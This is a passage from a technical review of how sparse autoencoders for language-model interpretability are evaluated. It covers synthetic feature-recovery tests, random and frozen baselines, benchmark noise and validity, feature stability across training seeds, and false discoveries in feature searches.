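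In one version of the test, every true feature was present equally often, in 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true features. In BatchTopK's dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. That is plausible, but the limit doesn't fit the data, because the number of features present varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 4.5. They also report that TopK had no comparable advantage on real activations, and attribute its success here to the simplified setting.

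In the other version, some features were far more common than others, as is usual in practice. The most common could be present in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four architectures reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is unsurprising because the most common tenth of features account for about 63% of occurrences, and so for roughly the same share of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore achieve most of the 0.71 explained variance without learning any of the rest. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

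The artificial data contain no noise, so the true dictionary, with the right features active, would score 1.0. Scores of 0.67 and 0.71 are well below that, so the experiment doesn't show that a dictionary could score 0.99 and still miss nearly all the true features. But dictionaries for language models don't score 0.99 either. The fully trained ones that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B scored between 0.80 and 0.89 with 160 active features.

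### Do independent features make the test unfair?

The artificial features occur independently, but properties of real text are correlated. Text that mentions Paris is more likely to mention France, and text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. An autoencoder that fails on independent features might do better on data structured like language.

Korznikov and colleagues accept that their data lack these correlations, but reply that three of the four architectures fail even in the simplified setting and that a more realistic one would only be harder. This reply overlooks that their setting is unrealistically hard in another respect. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, the directions overlap a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, approximate a random direction's overlap with its nearest neighbour as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions.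 By this formula, the overlap in Korznikov and colleagues' data is about two and a half times that in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have with a billion features.

*SynthSAEBench* is less open to the objection because its artificial features are correlated and many of them form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be present only if a general one is. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on it. In the table, recovery is the average similarity between true features and their closest matches.

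| Architecture | Active features | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The three weaker architectures therefore still did poorly even with correlation. With 100 active features, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but its average match was only 0.489. For comparison, each true direction in this benchmark has another true direction at a similarity of about 0.15. Still, the table supports explained variance more than Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion suggests, because at either L0, the architectures with higher explained variance generally had better recovery too. In these runs, explained variance was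 fairly good for ranking dictionaries by how well they recovered the true directions, though it was a poor measure of how much each one had recovered.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs on the benchmark don't support even that weaker use. Matryoshka had the best recovery in their main comparison, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. It selects features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that the true directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely.

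The two papers disagree about Matryoshka, which came last in one and first in the other. They used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified Matryoshka's training to keep more of its features in use, so the benchmark doesn't settle which design is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that strengthening the correlation in the data raised explained variance for most architectures but slightly reduced how well individual features detected the true ones. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' reply, because the score rose without the features getting better.

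### Why reconstruction does not single out the true dictionary

Training can fail to find the best solution, but there is also a more basic problem, which mathematicians call non-identifiability: different dictionaries can explain the same data equally well. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$D z = (D R)(R^{-1} z)$$

so the dictionary $DR$ with activations $R^{-1}z$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as $D$ with $z$. Requiring few active features rules out most choices of $R$, because $R^{-1}z$ would usually have many nonzero entries. It permits those that merely reorder or rescale the features, which do no harm. It can also permit others that change what the features mean.

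In the simplest case, two properties with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ always occur together and with equal strength. Every activation is then a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so a single feature in that direction reconstructs the data perfectly, and more sparsely than the true pair does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such properties without further assumptions.

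The answer is unique under some conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition based on the "spark" of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different exact reconstructions with at most $m$ active features. The three directions at 120 degrees used earlier have a spark of 3, so uniqueness is guaranteed for one active feature but not for two. For example, the activation $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_3$. An autoencoder that allows only positive feature activations excludes the second answer, but this restriction is again an assumption, not something found in the data.

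Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, with about 20 active features, easily meet this condition. The true dictionary therefore has only one way to rebuild each activation exactly from so few features. But this guarantee applies only to exact reconstructions, and autoencoders that explain 67% or 71% of the variance are far from exact, so many different dictionaries can do equally well.

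Two sparse autoencoders could have the same dictionary and explained variance but activate different features on a given token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. The theorem does not show that training usually produces such dictionaries.

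Nelson and colleagues also show that the solution becomes nearly unique when the reconstruction error is low, the data cover the activations densely, features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and features occur in varied combinations, with no two always together. Their modified autoencoder approximately satisfies the requirement on directions, and it had both lower error and more stable features than standard TopK. Good reconstruction therefore contributes to stability but isn't sufficient for it. By stability they mean that repeated training runs agree, which is necessary for finding the true features but doesn't guarantee that the runs have found them.

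*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the theory, notes that the positive results rely on extra information, in the form of explicit assumptions or additional access to the system, such as the ability to choose its inputs and observe its outputs.

### What a low score can show

Explained variance is most informative when it is low. If a dictionary scores 0.30, its reconstructions miss 70% of the variance, and an account of the model based on those features leaves out most of what the activations contain. A search through that dictionary could easily fail to find a backtracking feature even if the model represents backtracking. The same applies when researchers use a base model's dictionary on a chat model and the score drops sharply.

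A low score can also have simpler causes than a dictionary that lacks the relevant directions. A few long vectors can lower it by themselves, as in the example with one outlier among 1,000 tokens. A constant offset can do the same. If every reconstruction is wrong by the same vector, and that vector's squared length equals the variance, the score is 0 even though the features track every difference between tokens perfectly. Recomputing the score without the outliers, and again after subtracting the average error, distinguishes these cases from missing directions.

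## Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

A dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing most of the true features, so researchers also use other scores, such as how well a short explanation predicts when a feature is active. A null test checks whether a score is evidence of learning. The researcher computes it again in a case where no learning took place, for example on a language model with random weights. If the score is just as high there, a high score is no evidence of learning. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

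$$\frac{P(\text{learned} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{not learned} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not learned})}$$

Suppose 90% of dictionaries that learned something reach a certain score, and 10% of those that learned nothing also reach it. Reaching the score then multiplies the odds that a dictionary learned something by nine. If 90% of both kinds reach it, reaching it leaves the odds unchanged. So if random dictionaries score as well as trained ones, failing this null test shows that the score is a poor measure of learning, not that the trained dictionaries learned nothing.

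Heap and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on a randomised language model to test whether the usual scores reflect what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect what the autoencoder learned, by randomising part of the autoencoder and leaving the trained model unchanged.

### Dictionaries for untrained language models

Heap and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their TopK autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. They trained them on the ordinary models and on four altered versions:

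- Step 0 has the weights that Pythia's developers saved before training began.
- The fully re-randomised version has Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- The partly re-randomised version is the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and the trained output matrix.
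- The control is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding at every token, so that the word "wait" never looks the same twice.

For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing (judging which tokens activate the feature). The score is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions did worse on small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

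Reconstruction scores were also broadly closer between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. However, step 0 differed more from the trained model than the re-randomised versions did, especially in the total size of the feature activations. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights matters, since only the re-randomised versions preserve it. Loss recovered can't be used in this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstructions.

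Some obvious defects in a dictionary also had little effect on its explanation scores. On Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active per token had much lower explained variance than the standard one, but similar explanation scores. Training on only one million tokens, however, sharply lowered the explanation scores in the later layers.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

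The features differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues published a random sample of features from Pythia-6.9B. At step 0, one feature in layer 12 was active on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. In the fully re-randomised model, a feature in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Both features responded to the same string of letters across unrelated meanings. The trained model had a feature in layer 8 for phrases about economic development, though it also had one in layer 0 whose top examples all contained the word "Security".

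To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a feature most and calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "wait" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomised models it was lower and did not rise, so their features stayed active on only one or a few tokens.

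Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, because the control had consistently high entropy and its features meant nothing. It is useful when combined with the explanation score. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features spread over many tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained, so these are the best candidates for something the model learned. However, a feature that responds to a short list of words would still score well on both measures. For example, a feature active on "wait", "hmm" and "actually" has an entropy of about 1.1 and is easy to explain, but it may have nothing to do with reflection. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary.

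### Does a random network still carry real structure?

One reply to the null test is that a random network preserves the sparse structure of its input text. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random layer changes the directions but not $z$, so an autoencoder can still find the same sparse components. If one entry of $z$ stands for the word "trainers", the autoencoder can still find a feature for that word after the layer. This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks, but Heap and colleagues found that sparse structure remained visible in the output of a small random network with such steps.

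Heap and colleagues make this reply too, and add that random networks may also create some apparent sparsity of their own. In an experiment with artificial data, autoencoders needed far fewer active features to rebuild sparse inputs than to rebuild Gaussian noise. After both kinds of input had passed through a random two-layer network, most of that difference disappeared, and both outputs were fairly easy to rebuild with few active features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. But sparsity created by the network can't by itself produce high explanation scores, because an explanation describes text, and a feature can score well only if its activations still carry information about that text.

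The reply defends the dictionaries, but the explanation score still isn't evidence of learning, because a trained network receives the same text and could get the same score for the same reason.

It also suggests that the test should give different results when the input has less structure of its own. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. A rare word is already sparse and meaningful in the input, whereas a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) depends on where several pieces stand and needn't be rare.

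### Three ways to freeze an autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features respectively. Alongside the ordinary versions they trained three restricted ones:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random starting direction. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
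- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so what each feature responds to is arbitrary. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on explained variance, explanation accuracy, sparse probing and causal editing.

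Sparse probing tests whether single features correspond to concepts chosen in advance, such as a profession or the language of a text. For each concept, the researcher picks the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. A variant uses the best five features. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

For causal editing they used RAVEL, which tests whether an edit to the features changes one fact and leaves others alone. Given a sentence about Paris, the researcher uses a trained mask to select which feature activations to replace with those from "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect gets 0 on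 the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features. "Free share" is the part of each direction's squared length that training can set.

| Autoencoder | Free share | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
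| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the activations | 0% | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 100% | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Results for JumpReLU autoencoders were similar. Explained variance was 0.85 for the fully trained version, 0.79 for the soft-frozen one, 0.58 for the one with a frozen decoder and 0.60 for the one with a frozen encoder.

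GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 randomly chosen features and scored their accuracy by detection, using 100 passages per feature. The fully trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Some of the highest-scoring of these features corresponded to recognisable ideas, such as expressions about future deadlines.

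Random directions can rebuild so much because there are so many of them. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, and using it removes about 0.8% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 160 times on the remainder would remove $1 - 0.992^{160}$, or about 72%. An encoder chooses all its features at once and can't search as thoroughly, which may be why the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions reached only 0.43. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select from a rich random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

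One of the frozen decoders is also only partly random, because its directions follow the covariance of real activations and so point more often where those activations vary most. Using this information about the model raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

### Do the baselines match trained dictionaries?

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder with matched directions scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

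The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, but it has a lot of room to learn. A direction of length one at a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, which supplies $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the squared length. If a true feature's direction $f$ is perpendicular to $r$, as it very nearly will be in 2,304 dimensions, training can set $u = f$. The similarity between $d$ and $f$ is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

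Several such features can do better together. If ten of them have perpendicular starting directions, share the component $0.6f$ and are equally active, the shared part adds up faster than the random parts, and the similarity of their sum to $f$ is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 10 \times 0.8^2}} \approx 0.92$$

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen feature could reach a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out exact copies of true features, but not partial alignment of this kind.

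Korznikov and colleagues describe probing and editing as largely stable as the table's limits on decoder movement tighten from 0.80 to 0.95. But when the directions can't move at all, editing drops from 0.68 to 0.56 and explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43. So most of the soft-frozen decoder's gain over a frozen one on these two measures comes from the last 10% of freedom to move. On probing, however, the frozen decoders beat the soft-frozen ones.

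A soft-frozen dictionary is perhaps best compared to one that stopped training early. Korznikov and colleagues observed that a JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, while most of its directions were still close to their starting values, and finished at 0.86. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that loss recovered levels off before features stabilise. Both scores were good early in training, which is a reason to distrust them but doesn't mean that later training is useless.

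Another explanation for the frozen decoder's probing result is that sparse probing depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a published Gemma-2-2B dictionary, so that every feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. Probing accuracy with five features went from 0.858 to 0.857 and explanation accuracy stayed at 0.790, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

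Probing and explanation accuracy don't measure what the decoder learns, and freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn good detectors. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer null baseline for those two scores. It did worse on both, scoring 0.64 against 0.72 on probing and producing far fewer features with good explanations.

Chanin also made both halves of the dictionary random and adjusted its threshold to give the same L0 as the original. This fully random dictionary scored 0.744 on five-feature probing, 0.694 on explanation accuracy and 0.291 on RAVEL, all well below the original. But its probing and explanation scores are still far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Korznikov and colleagues attribute high probing scores to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.75 on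 five-feature probing may therefore not be evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

Significance tests also suggest that frozen variants don't generally match fully trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two 30 times on each score, across all three layers. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-feature probing and 20 on editing. These counts are slightly inflated because one of the Llama baselines clearly failed to train, with an explained variance of 0. But each autoencoder was trained only three times, so the tests could easily miss a real difference, and the 19 non-significant results on probing and editing don't establish a match.

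Many of the close results on editing come from layers where even the trained dictionaries barely worked. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so these layers provide little evidence on whether trained directions are better than random ones.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an explained variance of 0.79 or an explanation accuracy of 0.88 is not good evidence that a dictionary has found the model's true features, since an autoencoder whose directions are mostly random can reach both. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of autoencoder train all three baselines alongside it and report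 the gap on each score separately.

### Which benchmarks can be trusted

A small gap between a trained dictionary and a random one can mean that the dictionaries are equally good or that the benchmark can't detect the difference. Chanin examined six SAEBench scores for this problem. They are sparse probing, explanation accuracy, RAVEL, two scores based on ablation, and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

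Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man. The researcher ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The researcher ablates the features that most affect one classifier and checks whether its accuracy falls more than that of the others.

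Chanin first measured noise by running each benchmark five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two dictionaries with one run each must differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. On a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 65,000 features, this came to 0.004 for RAVEL, 0.008 for sae-probes with five features, 0.016 for explanation accuracy and 0.035 for ordinary one-feature probing. By that standard, a single run couldn't detect the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' best frozen decoder and the trained dictionary. TPP was much noisier. With ten ablated features, the usual setting, its average score was 0.025 and its standard deviation 0.010.

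A precise benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also compared the scores with known answers on *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 true features. He trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 features each, using five architectures at seven levels of L0. To measure their quality, he paired each learned direction with a separate true one and averaged the cosine similarities. He then used rank correlation to check whether a benchmark ranked the dictionaries in the same order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

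Sparse probing tracked the dictionaries' true quality fairly well, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features they had room to learn. But on the simplest tasks, with 16 features per classifier, accuracy was too close to its maximum to distinguish most trained dictionaries. It was above 0.99 for almost all of them, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

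TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with dictionary quality at the usual setting. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten ablated features but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better dictionaries tended to score worse at 500. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The remaining test followed dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B through training. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP both declined as training went on, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. That is possible, since the sparsity penalty rewards absorption, but given the results on artificial data, a fault in the benchmarks is more likely. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

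The other scores generally improved with training, and sae-probes was the best of them at distinguishing four dictionaries with very different designs. Small design differences were much harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each and calculated 34 scores for every one. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds.

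RAVEL and explanation accuracy have low noise, but nobody can check them against *SynthSAEBench*, because its features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. It is therefore still unknown whether a higher score on either metric reflects a dictionary closer to the model's true features.

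## Features that vary with the seed or pass a test by chance

Benchmarks score whole dictionaries, but researchers usually make claims about single features. Such a claim can depend on chance in two ways. Training starts from random weights, so another run might not have learned the feature. And a researcher who searches tens of thousands of features for one that correlates with a behaviour will find some that correlate by chance.

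### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an autoencoder's features depend on its starting weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. Most of their tests used autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on activations from 8 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a Pythia-160M feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

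They paired features across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, because separately trained dictionaries number their features independently. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing the two most similar features first would match A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

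Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same rule. Unrelated directions would almost never pass, because in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions to any given one typically has a similarity of about 0.15. The cutoff of 0.7 is a choice, but its exact position matters less because the similarities fell into a high cluster and a low one.

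By this rule, two Pythia-160M dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew or used more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. The 30% figure comes from one large TopK dictionary, so it is not a general rate for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in the conference version of the paper, suggest that TopK's abrupt cutoff creates more points where training can get stuck.

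The number of features active per token can greatly affect how many are stable across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Without retraining, a researcher can also use six statistics from a single run to estimate roughly which features will recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, these statistics ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

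Autoencoders can also have similar features because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another group had used these autoencoders to match features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

### Artefacts, or samples from a larger pool?

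The unshared features could be artefacts of the random initialisation. Or the model could have far more true features than one dictionary can hold, so that each run learns a different subset.

The simplest version of the pool explanation doesn't fit the data. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, the share of a run's features missing from all eight others would be

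$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3%. The actual share was about 35%. So if there is a pool, some of its features must be much less likely to turn up than others. Thirty-five percent of 32,768 is about 11,500 features per run. If each of these had a 1% chance of appearing in a given run, the pool would need about 1.15 million of them. That isn't impossible, but it is a lot for one block of a model with 160 million parameters.

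Paulo and Belrose's best evidence for a pool is that some unshared features have good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, although its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. This is weak evidence, because features of random networks can have good explanations too. Features that appeared in more runs also had better explanations on average.

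*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports a third possibility, that many unstable features are arbitrary mixtures of true ones. Its experiment used artificial activations generated from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of those directions lying in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because nothing in the data favoured one set of axes within it. The paper doesn't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

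The same study trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. It used a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's, counting any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned substrings far more often (39% against 11%). More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

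Recurrence also did well on a null test that explanation scores fail. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed.

That makes recurrence useful evidence of learning, but a feature can recur and still be an artefact. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, which is the same in every run, so different seeds can produce the same misleading feature. A more stable dictionary also does not necessarily fit the model better. In ReLU autoencoders with about 60 active features, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

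### Do matched features do the same thing?

Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them or matched features to a dictionary with random directions.

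These were image models, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But Li also gives a formula for the difference between two features' contributions at the layer where they are ablated, and it holds for any model:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If the directions are identical and the activations are equally strong, but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 1, the same as if the second feature had contributed nothing.

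The formula also shows that a cutoff of 0.7 is lenient. If $c$ is 0.7 and both features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, the lowest possible error is 0.51, at $r = 0.7$. Reducing the error to 0.25 would require a $c$ of about 0.87. In Li's main tests, the formula with the 25% limit correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for at least 98.7% of pairs. So Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of features with a recognisable counterpart, and the share with an interchangeable one could be lower.

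### Extracting a core by repeated training

One response to unstable features is to keep only those that persist. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. "Distillation" here means reducing a dictionary to a small core of features, not distilling a language model. They later renamed the paper *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders* for ICML 2026.

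They began with a published Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 features and chose a first core from it. They then repeated the following cycle seven times:

1. Train a new autoencoder in which the core features keep their encoder weights from the previous cycle. Everything else, including the core's own decoder directions, starts again from random values.
2. Score each feature in the core and in the smallest nested group by multiplying its activation by how fast the model's next-token loss changes along its direction. To favour features that matter a lot on some tokens, use a high percentile of this product across tokens, such as the 99th.
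3. Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the next core.

The final core consists of the 197 features that they selected in both of the last two cycles, about 0.3% of the dictionary.

The seven runs behind the 197 features were not independent. Each one received the previous core's encoder weights and could not change them, so a feature only had to remain useful and didn't have to be rediscovered. A feature that first appeared in the sixth cycle could enter the final core after being selected just once more.

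As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling froze a random core of the same size. During training, the autoencoder almost stopped using the random core but kept using the distilled one. The distilled core is therefore better than random directions, but 197 ordinary trained features might have passed the same test and would have been a fairer control. The size of the core also depends on the settings. When Martin-Linares and Ling allowed only 20 to 80 active features, few features carried over from one cycle to the next.

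Dictionaries built around the core had less absorption and better RAVEL scores than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries, but their explanation scores dropped sharply at the sparsest settings. So the core may be a good starting point for training, whether or not its members are true features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a more direct way to select persistent features. The researchers pooled features from independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary built from the features that recurred least did much worse.

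### Chance findings among 65,536 features

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can yield false discoveries when a researcher searches it for features related to some behaviour. Suppose the researcher tests each of 65,536 features for a difference between reasoning text and other text, and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. A feature with no real connection to reasoning has a 1% chance of passing. If none of the features has any connection, the expected number that pass is

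$$65{,}536 \times 0.01 \approx 655$$

So if 1,000 features pass, about two thirds of them could be there by chance.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.01 by the number of tests gives about 0.00000015, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 1% but also rejects many real but weak associations. Another is to retest the selected features on fresh text, where only about seven of the 655 that passed by chance would pass again. A third is to accept some false discoveries and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of them among the selected features.

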